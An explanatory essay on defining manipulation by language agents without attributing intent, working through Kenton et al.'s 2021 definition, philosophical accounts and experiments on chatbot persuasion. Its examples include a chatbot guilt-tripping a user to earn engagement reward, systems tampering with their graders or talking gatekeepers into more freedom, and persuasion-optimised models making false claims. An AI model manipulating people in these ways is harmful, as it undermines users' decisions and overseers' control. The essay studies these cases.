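# Defining manipulation by language agents without attributing intent

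## The 2021 proposal and the terms it uses

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that lies somewhere between giving them good reasons and forcing them. Everyday examples include flattery, guilt trips and false urgency. Philosophers have tried since the 1970s to work out what such cases have in common, and many of their definitions require that the manipulator intend to steer somebody. That requirement is hard to apply to a chatbot that flatters a user into staying online, because researchers still disagree about whether such a chatbot intends anything.

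An intent-free definition avoids this problem because people can apply it without deciding what the system intends or believes. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposed one for AI systems that communicate in text. Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving wrote the paper at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under their definition, whether a system manipulates someone depends on what happens to that person and whether it furthers the system's objective.

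### Harm by accident

The paper's general subject is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, and in particular how designers fail at this by mistake. It uses the term misspecification for such a mistake, meaning a gap between what the designer intended and what they built. The gap can come from the training data, as when a model trained on web text picks up the web's errors and prejudices. It can come from the training process, as when a question-answering system whose answers affect the world learns to make self-fulfilling prophecies because those are easier to get right. It can also arise when the system meets a situation the designer never considered.

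The objective itself can also be wrong. Designers who cannot measure what people want usually reward a stand-in for it. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write summaries and scored them with a second model that imitated human judgement. Eventually, the summaries got high scores from the second model but low scores from people.

Kenton and colleagues focused on cases where a system manipulates people although no human wanted it to. They set aside job losses, users' misplaced trust, and scammers who use chatbots to write their letters. They worried most about two forms of manipulation. In feedback tampering, the system manipulates the people who grade it into giving it higher grades. In the other, it persuades a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as access to the internet or control of physical machinery.

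In the paper, a *language agent* is a machine-learning system that acts only by producing text for people. The authors concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since someone could connect the text output to a machine. A later essay, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, uses the term for larger architectures that call a language model repeatedly to plan and act. The 2021 definition uses the narrower, text-only sense.

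During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model to raise or lower a number. Engineers call the number *reward* if they want it high and *loss* if they want it low. The *training objective*, which the paper calls the "base objective", is the loss or reward that training optimises, such as predicting the next word correctly or winning a rater's approval. A trained model may end up pursuing a goal of its own, a *learned objective*, which the paper calls the "mesa-objective". The two can differ without anybody noticing. For example, a model that raters reward for good answers might come to pursue confident-sounding answers instead, and the difference would show only when the most confident-sounding answer wasn't the best one.

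### Why the authors left intent out

Kenton and colleagues give their reasons while discussing a related idea, building an AI that at least *tries* to do what people want. They write that nobody knows how to express the "fuzzy notion" of an AI trying to do something mathematically.

That obstacle has shrunk since Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally defined intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which Everitt co-wrote. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed under that action. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to collect the money. He would still want the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so destroying the car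 was a side effect. Ward and colleagues apply a behavioural version of this test to language models, but that version matches the agent's own reasons only if the agent is "robustly optimal" and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. Those are a lot to assume about a real chatbot. They also say that no theory of intention for AI is universally accepted.

The 2021 proposal rejects simply asking a system what it is trying to do, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer. Recent evidence mostly supports this. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a study in which models from six laboratories predicted their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour, which is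 close to none. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Asking a model about itself reliably made its answers more flattering. The study measured predictions of behaviour rather than statements of aims, but if a system cannot tell how often it will give way, there is reason to doubt its account of why it does.

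*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a narrower setting. In its experiment, faithful self-report appeared late in training, well after the model had learned the task, and without any explicit training for it. Self-reports may therefore become usable evidence for some models, but an investigator studying an arbitrary commercial chatbot cannot assume that its self-reports are faithful.

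The remaining reason was that Kenton and colleagues found it unclear whether the systems of their day had intentions at all. Measurement alone does not settle this, since people disagree about what counts as intent. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use the term only for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour affects an objective, and they say they take no view on machine minds. They also say that Kenton and colleagues "avoid the issue of intent entirely". Philosophers disagree about whether even a human manipulator needs to be aware of an intent to manipulate.

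Kenton and colleagues point out that researchers had made more formal progress on *incentives* than on intent. An agent has an incentive to influence something, such as a person's mood, if doing so would raise its reward. The paper also draws on the work of William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, who study animal communication. They count a signal as deceptive when a receiver registers it, responds in a way that benefits the signaller, and is wrong about what the signal means. A biologist can apply this definition to a bird's false alarm call without deciding what the bird believes. Kenton and colleagues adopted it for deception, with a small change, and gave their definition of manipulation the same structure.

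### The seven tactics and the definition

The paper's discussion of manipulation begins with a case in which the human wants to do A and the language agent wants the human to do B. It then lists seven tactics the agent might use. The agent might charm the human with praise or shallow sympathy. It might make the human feel guilty for preferring A, or make them feel bad about themself and imply that choosing A would confirm the feeling ("negging"). It might apply peer pressure by suggesting that the human's friends would disapprove, or gaslight the human by making them doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the agent's. It might also threaten to withdraw from the conversation, or play on the human's fears about some aspect of A.

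The 2021 paper adapts these tactics from the philosopher Robert Noggle's 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in which a man called Irving tries to influence a woman called Tonya. Noggle listed ten tactics. The paper leaves out three: exaggerating the merits of an option, putting someone in a mood that makes the option seem more fitting than it is, and doing a small favour first so that the person feels obliged. The omission matters little, because the list only illustrates the idea, and an agent that exaggerates can still meet the definition. More strikingly, the paper introduces manipulation with a case in which an agent "wants" something, but its definition doesn't use the language of intention.

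They also warn that not everyone will accept all seven as manipulation. For example, if A is dangerous, frightening the human away from it may be proper.

Noggle's entry sorts philosophical accounts of manipulation into three families. One treats it as bypassing reason, another as trickery, the third as pressure, and Kenton and colleagues found that none of them would do alone. Trickery leaves out charm and peer pressure, for instance, while pressure leaves out trickery. So they joined all three with "or". On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if it meets these conditions:

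- **Clause 1.** The human registers something from the agent.
- **Clause 2a.** The human responds in a way that "benefits the agent". This is the benefit condition, and the agent's objective is the measure of benefit.
- **Clause 2b.** The response results from at least one of three causes:
  - (i) "the human's rational deliberation has been bypassed", where rational deliberation is a person's weighing of reasons for and against a belief or choice;
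  - (ii) the human has adopted "a faulty mental state", such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt;
  - (iii) the human is under pressure, because the agent attaches a cost to refusing what it asks.

Clauses 1, 2a and 2b must all hold, but any one of the three causes is enough for 2b.

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot by rewarding it for every further message a user sends. Just before midnight, a user named Dana writes that she is going to bed. The chatbot answers, "Already? I thought tonight meant something to you. I was here when nobody else picked up." Dana types "sorry, you're right" and stays for another half hour.

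Dana read the message, so clause 1 holds. Her half hour of further messages raised the reward, which satisfies 2a. She stayed out of guilt, although she had done the chatbot no wrong, so cause (ii) is present. It is harder to say whether the message also bypassed her deliberation, but the definition doesn't require deciding that or whether the chatbot wanted company.

Small changes to the story can change whether it meets the definition. If the chatbot had said it would not speak to Dana tomorrow if she left now, that cost would count as pressure, even if she gave in with a clear head. If it had truthfully reminded her that a job application was due at midnight, she might have stayed just as long and brought it just as much reward, but for a reason she could check, so 2b would not be met. If the company had rewarded only accurate answers, Dana's staying would have brought the chatbot no reward,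 and the same guilt trip would count as an error under the benefit condition. If Dana had ignored the guilt trip and gone to bed, it would not have been manipulation, because the definition covers only influence that works and has no separate category for attempts.

Noggle's entry separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is immoral. Kenton and colleagues answer only the first, and explicitly take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. They want to identify when manipulation occurs so that people can reduce it where appropriate, and they would rather flag a case that benefits the human than miss it.

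### The looser gloss and Rudinow's "weakness"

Much writing about AI uses a shorter definition: manipulation is influence that bypasses rational agency or exploits psychological weaknesses. Recent papers use similar wording. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as shaping people's beliefs, emotions or decisions by "exploiting vulnerabilities in how they make judgments". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes it as getting around informed reasoning by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. The bypassing half of the definition is much older. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) traces the formula "bypass or subvert" to the philosopher Lawrence Stern and judges it the most popular account of what distinguishes manipulation.

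However, the gloss is an inaccurate summary of the 2021 definition. It omits the benefit condition, so it counts a chatbot's accidental blunders as manipulation. It doesn't cover pressure separately, so it can miss threats that work on people who have no particular weakness. The word "exploits" also suggests a purpose, which the definition was meant to avoid.

Describing manipulation in terms of weakness goes back at least to Joel Rudinow's 1978 article "Manipulation", one of the first philosophical papers on the subject. In his main example, which Noggle (2021) quotes at length in *Manipulation in Politics*, a man called Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses him. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with a police escort and gets his bed. Noggle observes that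 Smith influences the police and the officer in different ways. The police now believe he is a suicide risk, while the officer knows exactly what Smith is doing but has no viable alternative to admitting him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudinow first proposed that A attempts to manipulate S if and only if A attempts to influence S's behaviour "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final version therefore lists only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

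Kenton and colleagues cite Rudinow for the either-or form of their clause 2b, but they took little else from him. His formula defines an *attempt* and refers to a *supposed* weakness, one the manipulator believes the target has. Applying either notion requires a view of what is in the manipulator's mind. The 2021 definition uses neither, and it counts pressure whether or not the target has a weakness.

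The 2021 definition also covers some deception that Rudinow's excludes, because he denied that every lie meant to steer someone is manipulation. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) retells his case of a man at a fork in the road who knowingly sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk. In Todd's version, the man gets a dollar for every car that ends up there. Rudinow held that the man deceives the travellers without manipulating them, because he takes advantage of a goal they already have and does not try to change it. If a language agent gave the directions and received reward instead of dollars, the case would satisfy every clause of the 2021 definition, since the travellers would hear the directions, form a false belief, and drive to Minsk because of it, which would increase the agent's reward.

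## Bypassing rational deliberation, and how that differs from persuasion

The first cause in clause 2b covers cases in which the influence bypasses a person's weighing of reasons. The travellers who end up in Minsk are a different case, because they reason well and their only mistake is a false belief.

Kenton and colleagues never define legitimate persuasion, so it is whatever remains when none of the three causes is present. The clauses on faulty mental states and pressure cover lies and threats, which are fairly easy to recognise. Separating manipulation from persuasion therefore depends mostly on the bypassing clause, and many disputed cases depend on what "bypassed" means.

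In their 2021 paper, Kenton and colleagues attribute the idea of bypassing to the philosopher Joseph Raz. They admit that it is unclear what counts as bypassing, but use the word without choosing a reading. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in March 2026, covers the main candidates. These readings lead to different verdicts on the seven tactics in the 2021 paper: charm, guilt trips, negging, peer pressure, gaslighting, threats to withdraw, and playing on fears.

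### No deliberation at all

In the strictest sense, an influence bypasses deliberation when the person does not deliberate at all. The usual example is an imaginary subliminal advert that makes people buy a Coke without their noticing the message or weighing the decision. Real subliminal adverts almost certainly don't work this well, and neither does hypnosis. If they did, almost everyone would readily call them manipulative.

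None of the seven tactics meets this standard. People who feel flattered or frightened still think about what to do, even if they think badly. Dana, the user of the companion chatbot, felt guilty but still made a decision. A language agent also acts only through text, and reading text usually prompts some thought. Under this interpretation, the clause would therefore apply to almost nothing a language agent does.

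### Influence the person does not notice

A looser reading requires only that the person not be consciously aware of the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave the best-known version in 2019. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of.

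The bypassing account works well for framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. The patient thinks about the number but doesn't notice that the wording has swayed the decision. A language agent could frame choices this way constantly, since it chooses the wording of every option it presents.

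Among the seven tactics, gaslighting fits best, because it stops working once the person sees what is going on. Charm and negging fit when the person takes the compliment or the slight at face value. Playing on fears may or may not fit, because people notice that they are afraid, but perhaps not that the agent has steered their attention towards the frightening part. Guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, but people commonly call them manipulation. A threat to withdraw works only if the person notices it.

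Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's *aim* has to be hidden. Noggle's counterexample is a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants, but the nagging still looks manipulative. The reply is also hard to apply to language agents, because a hidden aim seems to require an aim. An investigator could instead look at facts about the deployment that the user doesn't know, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot.

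Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much difference such knowledge makes. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy using facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group received no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

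Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with the label, so the label made no real difference. Among people who had read the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. Roughly half of the chatbot's average effect therefore depended on people not knowing what it was there to do. These averages don't show whether everyone became half as persuadable or some people stopped listening.

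People who had read the instructions also rated the conversation as *more* manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, although less was hidden from them. This is a problem for the view that hiddenness is what makes influence manipulative. A defender could plausibly answer that the card described the concealment, and so only let people recognise what the other groups had missed. But then people can still see hidden influence as manipulative after it has been exposed. Covertness makes influence more effective and is often a sign of manipulation, but the guilt trips and threats show that manipulation should not be defined by it.

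### Non-rational influence and the smoking warnings

Raz's own description is broader. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this reading, the person still deliberates and may know about the influence, but something other than a reason is decisive.

Raz's description covers most of the seven tactics. Charm, guilt trips, negging and playing on fears all arouse feelings that may have little to do with the merits of the choice. Gaslighting fits too, because it makes people defer to the agent on matters they would otherwise have judged for themselves. Peer pressure is less clear. If Dana's friends really would disapprove of her plan, she might reasonably take that into account, and an agent that mentions it once has arguably given her a reason. A threat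 to withdraw falls outside Raz's description because it makes one of the options worse. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers such threats only through its separate clause on pressure.

The breadth of this reading causes trouble in other cases. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby pointed in 2012 to graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking. Suppose a smoker who already knows that cigarettes cause cancer sees a photograph of a diseased lung and quits. The photograph worked through disgust and fear rather than new information, so it introduced a non-rational influence into her deliberation and counts as manipulation on this reading. Yet it is far from obvious that such a health warning is manipulative.

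Other cases raise the same problem as health warnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the Golden Rule, which asks people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Another example is dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer little rational basis for judging what the applicant is like from day to day. If all of these are manipulative, the word no longer picks out much that people would want to prevent. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition includes the smoking case.

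One possible solution is to count fitting emotions as rational. Fear is an appropriate response to a deadly habit, so a picture that arouses it may help the smoker give the danger its proper weight. But this requires a way to tell which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question that "bypassing" was supposed to answer. It also makes the bypassing clause largely redundant in cases like Dana's. If the problem with her guilt is that she had done nothing wrong, the clause on faulty mental states already covers it.

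### Gorin's politician

The smoking warnings suggest that an influence can bypass reason without being manipulative. Gorin (2014) argued in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulation can also work through a person's reasoning.

In his main example, a politician called Jones is running for US president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture in public, although he is very sceptical that God exists. Some listeners conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones relies on their reasoning rather than bypassing it, because the quotations would win him no votes if his listeners couldn't recognise shared faith as a reason to support someone.

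The natural response is that Jones *subverts* the voters' reasoning even if he doesn't bypass it. Gorin considers several things this could mean and finds a counterexample to each. For example, it might mean causing a state of mind, such as panic, that stops people from thinking properly. But a doctor can get a patient to refuse a treatment by quoting its death rate, when quoting the survival rate would have led her to accept it. He doesn't cause any such state of mind, but only takes advantage of a bias she already has.

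Subverting might instead mean leading people away from what they really have good reason to do. Gorin's counterexample is a candidate called Green, who cares only about global warming and knows she would lose if she said so. She asks polling experts what voters want, adopts the popular positions on all other issues, and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that these positions are also correct, so the people who vote for her platform have good reason to do so. Once in office, she pushes through climate policies that most of them oppose. Gorin thinks she has manipulated them with good arguments. He explains that manipulators choose arguments for their effect, and a good argument can be as effective as a bad one.

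Jones's case poses no great problem for the 2021 definition as a whole, because his voters hold a false belief about his faith, which satisfies another part of clause 2b. Green's is harder, though her voters were arguably mistaken about what she would do in office. Gorin's clearest case is a man who plans to tell someone an enormous lie in two months. To earn her trust, he gives her sensible advice, makes sound arguments and tells her the truth. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin holds that he was manipulating her all along. If a language agent did the same, the 2021 definition would probably count it as persuasion, because her reasoning was sound, her trust was well founded and the agent put no pressure on her.

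In these cases the difference lies in the speaker's motive, which an intent-free definition cannot use. It is also unclear whether such a definition should try to capture this difference. Training selects a language agent's behaviour by its effect on the reward. If choosing arguments for their effect were enough for manipulation, every sound argument from a chatbot that learned to argue through such training would be manipulative, and the definition could not distinguish a good tutor from a swindler.

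### Making deliberation worse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three other accounts, which still treat manipulation as hostile to reason but don't require it to bypass reason. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately "fails to track reasons", whether or not it damages the target's rationality. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons to make them either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

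These proposals handle the difficult cases better. A picture of a diseased lung probably improves the deliberation of a smoker who has never taken the statistics seriously, so on Hanna's account it need not be manipulative. Jones's voters back him for a bad reason even if he is the best candidate, which is the kind of failure Renzo describes. Green's arguments were good, but she would have argued for something else if the polls had been different, so her way of choosing arguments didn't track reasons.

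All three philosophers build intention into their accounts, so an intent-free definition would have to remove it. Gorin's later proposal works best without it. A developer can ask whether a bad argument would have received as much reward as a good one if it had worked equally well on the user. If so, the training doesn't track reasons, whatever the agent intends. A companion chatbot that receives reward for every message fails this test. A tutoring system does better if its reward depends on whether pupils can later solve new problems on their own. But the test applies to training methods, so a user who wants to know whether a particular message manipulated her would still need another test.

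Noggle raises the more basic question of whose reasons, or what kind of reasons, an influence has to interfere with. Philosophers distinguish the reasons a person recognises from the reasons there actually are, and moral reasons from prudential ones. Another of Gorin's cases shows how much the choice matters. Jacques believes in God, and believes he would have no reason to go on living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and takes his own life. His deliberation went well by the reasons he recognised, but terribly wrong by the reasons he arguably ought to have recognised.

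Both standards create problems for developers of language agents. If only the user's own beliefs and values count, an agent may exploit any mistake the user already makes, as James did. If the user's actual reasons count, even ones the user doesn't recognize, the developer has to decide what users have reason to do, including how they should vote. "Worsening deliberation" describes what is wrong with manipulation better than "bypassing" does, but until somebody settles which standard to use, two people applying that description might reach different results.

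### Where Google DeepMind drew the line

Three years after the original proposal, a larger group at Google DeepMind and elsewhere defined both sides of the boundary. The group included Kenton, Everitt and Susser. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" as the general term for influence that people can in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both consist of AI outputs that are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. The means are different:

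- **Rational persuasion** provides people with "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence".
- **Manipulation** exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making.

The word "degrade" makes this definition closer to Hanna's idea of making deliberation worse than to bypassing. El-Sayed and colleagues also use Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influences that *bypass* reason, which work outside a person's awareness, and influences that *counter* it by arousing emotions the person is well aware of. Dana's guilt belongs with the second kind. Read strictly, the 2021 clause doesn't cover her case, because nothing bypassed her deliberation, but the 2024 definition does if the guilt made her decision worse.

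They quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as influencing people "intentionally and covertly", but leave both adverbs out of their own definition of manipulative outputs. They also drop the benefit condition. An output only has to be *likely* to work, so a guilt trip that the user ignores can still be manipulative, unlike under the 2021 definition.

El-Sayed and colleagues judge whether persuasion is rational by its process rather than its outcome. Someone might use good reasons to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal, only for the child to be allergic to it. The persuasion was still rational, even though the outcome was harmful. By contrast, an argument in technical language that the listener cannot follow is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, even if the argument is sound.

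They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), El-Sayed, Akbulut and other colleagues added that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's own scrutiny. This requirement is sensible, but a false claim will also withstand scrutiny by someone who cannot check it.

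### Chatbots that argue with facts

The largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots make this distinction somewhat harder to draw. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position and assigned it at random to one of eight strategies. These included telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and concentrating on facts and evidence. For one of the eight, the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

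Models with the information instructions were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instructions. Moral appeals did worse than the simple instructions. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

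The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were rated accurate under the information instructions, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that if all the most persuasive settings were combined, almost 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

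One part of the experiment resembles the accidents that Kenton and colleagues worried about in 2021. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had it choose among at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. Among the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for false claims.

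These conversations did not bypass anyone's deliberation in the strict sense. Participants could stop after two turns, but they argued about politics with the model for seven on average. The models didn't rely on non-rational influence either, since a statistic is the right kind of input to deliberation even when it is wrong. Participants could see the claims but not the purpose behind them. Half of the effect disappeared in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment, which used the same information instructions. This is some evidence of covert influence in these conversations.

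People are best described as having deliberated using inaccurate claims. On Hanna's or Renzo's view, that may count as manipulation if the claims led someone to a worse conclusion. El-Sayed and colleagues would count the inaccurate claims as misrepresenting information, and the accurate ones in the same conversation as rational persuasion. The 2021 definition can cover the inaccurate claims more directly, because a person who believes a made-up statistic has adopted a faulty mental state.

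The chatbots' inaccurate claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason the chatbots were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, too, inaccurate claims added no persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

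That is only mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people were not giving true claims more weight than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which assistants argued for true or false answers to survey questions and were no more persuasive when they argued for the true ones. The conversations lasted little more than a minute on average, so participants had hardly any time to check what they were told. They did deliberate, but this did not help them tell true answers from false ones.

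The number of claims a chatbot makes is a stronger reason to suspect that it bypasses deliberation. With the information instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. If those conversations lasted the usual nine minutes, a new claim arrived about every 20 seconds. Nobody can weigh evidence that fast, so people may fall back on a mental shortcut, such as assuming that a side with so much to say must have a strong case. El-Sayed and colleagues would call it manipulation if a chatbot exploited that shortcut and made people's decisions worse.

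*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the quantity and speed of an AI's writing affect how persuasive it is. The AI systems beat elite debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. In the first round, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This doesn't show why quantity works. More claims may overwhelm people, or they may give people more reasons, which would be persuasion in the best sense if the claims were true.

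Facts do not always make a model more persuasive, either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information instructions on seven newer models with 19,145 participants and found no overall advantage. The instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but they cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Supplying more information is therefore one way that some models persuade, and a developer could not detect manipulation just by counting claims.

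Selective use of true claims is a difficult case. If a chatbot gives a user 25 true claims in favour of a policy and leaves out the ten that count against it, this would most likely count as persuasion under the 2021 definition, because she has deliberated, every claim she believes is true, and she is under no pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among persuasive mechanisms, in a group that they rate as an intermediate risk, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. Barristers also select facts that favour their side, but in court the other side has a barrister too. The participants in these experiments heard only one side and had to think of the objections themselves.

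## Faulty mental states and pressure, and how manipulation differs from deception

A user who hears 25 true claims in favour of a policy and none of the ten against it may hold no false belief. The clause on faulty mental states could still apply to her, because Kenton and colleagues meant it to cover a fault in any mental state, including desires and emotions. The philosophical article the clause is based on also covers what people pay attention to.

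### What makes a mental state faulty

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compared a manipulator to someone operating another person's "psychological levers". He named three levers (belief, desire and emotion) and held that each has an ideal setting. On his account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from that setting.

A belief should be true, and a lie is the plainest way to violate that ideal. Noggle added an ideal for attention, that people should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the matter at hand. An accurate red herring violates this ideal by bringing something irrelevant into a person's reasoning, and so does leaving out a relevant fact. In one of his examples, a charity collects money for a good cause but doesn't mention that a very large share goes on overheads, including high salaries for its administrators. By this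 standard, the one-sided chatbot leaves its user in a faulty state, since she decides without considering ten relevant facts. Whether the 2021 definition covers her case therefore depends on whether faulty attention counts as a faulty mental state. Kenton and colleagues give beliefs, desires and emotions as examples but don't mention attention.

A desire is faulty when it doesn't match what the person believes she has most reason to do. Temptation works by producing such a desire. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, he doesn't need to say anything false. A companion chatbot could also tempt a user without saying anything false, by offering one more chapter of a story when she has just said she needs to sleep.

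Emotions can be faulty even when the beliefs behind them are true. In one of Noggle's cases, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul dislikes her, so he tries to make Peter angry about the cancellation when only disappointment is warranted. In another, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up possible layoffs at Jill's workplace because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. Jill has good reason to worry about her job, but the worry is now affecting a decision it has nothing to do with.

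Anne Barnhill's 2014 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds the condition that the person falls short of these ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in the present context. Kenton and colleagues mention this condition but leave it out of their definition. If a health chatbot frightens a patient into taking her medicine by exaggerating the danger of a missed dose, Barnhill's wording might not count this as manipulation. The 2021 clause does count it, because the patient's fear is excessive whether or not it does her good.

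### By whose standard?

Noggle conceded that nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant, or settled criteria for which emotion a situation calls for. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about whether to be angry or merely annoyed. He considered judging these things by an objective standard, the target's standard or the influencer's, and chose the influencer's. On his account, an influencer manipulates someone by trying to move them away from what the influencer considers ideal for that person.

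Noggle judged manipulation by the influencer's own ideals for two reasons. First, lying works in a similar way, since a liar says what he doesn't believe, even if it turns out to be true. Second, people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it, and they can be sure only of their own ideals. Noggle accepted some odd results of this view. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fears does not manipulate anyone, because he thinks the fears are appropriate, although he does wrong in other ways. A child who sulks does not manipulate anyone either if he sincerely believes that his wishes matter more than other people's.

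An intent-free definition cannot use the influencer's standard. Applying it to Dana's companion chatbot would require an investigator to find out how much guilt the chatbot thinks Dana ought to feel, how much it thinks she already feels, and what effect it expects its message to have. Noggle admitted that such things are very hard to establish even about another person. He concluded that people should examine their own motives rather than try to punish each other's manipulation, but that advice does not help someone test a commercial product.

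Noggle's reasons also carry less weight here. The parallel with lying matters little if the accompanying definition of deception doesn't depend on the deceiver's beliefs either. He also objected that, under the other standards, people could manipulate others without knowing it, but Kenton and colleagues were worried about just this kind of accident.

That leaves two standards for judging whether a mental state is faulty, an objective one and the target's own. Kenton and colleagues do not choose between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna favours an objective standard, while Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent. An objective standard is hard to avoid for beliefs, because someone who believes a lie sees nothing wrong with her belief. For desires, Noggle's ideal already depends on the target's own view, since it compares what she wants with what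 she thinks she has reason to do.

Emotions are the difficult case. Most people would say that Dana owes a chatbot no apology for going to bed, so by an objective standard her guilt is unwarranted. But if Dana considers the chatbot a friend and believes it is unkind to leave a friend who is upset, her guilt is fitting by her own standard. An evaluator who applies the objective standard has to overrule Dana about her own friendships, while one who applies hers has to accept the guilt trip, even if the chatbot spent months encouraging the belief that makes it work. A possible compromise is to ask what Dana thought appropriate before she started using the chatbot, though few evaluators will have a record of that.

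### Deception and manipulation, clause by clause

Kenton and colleagues adapted their definition of deception from research on animal signals. A language agent deceives a human if:

- the human registers something, Y, from the agent, "which may include the withholding of a signal";
- the human responds in a way that benefits the agent and "is appropriate if Y means X";
- X is not the case.

Deception has the same benefit condition as manipulation, but the fault in the human's response is different. A deceived person responds in a way that would make sense if her false belief about the situation were true. A person can be manipulated without being wrong about the situation, as long as her response results from one of the three causes in clause 2b.

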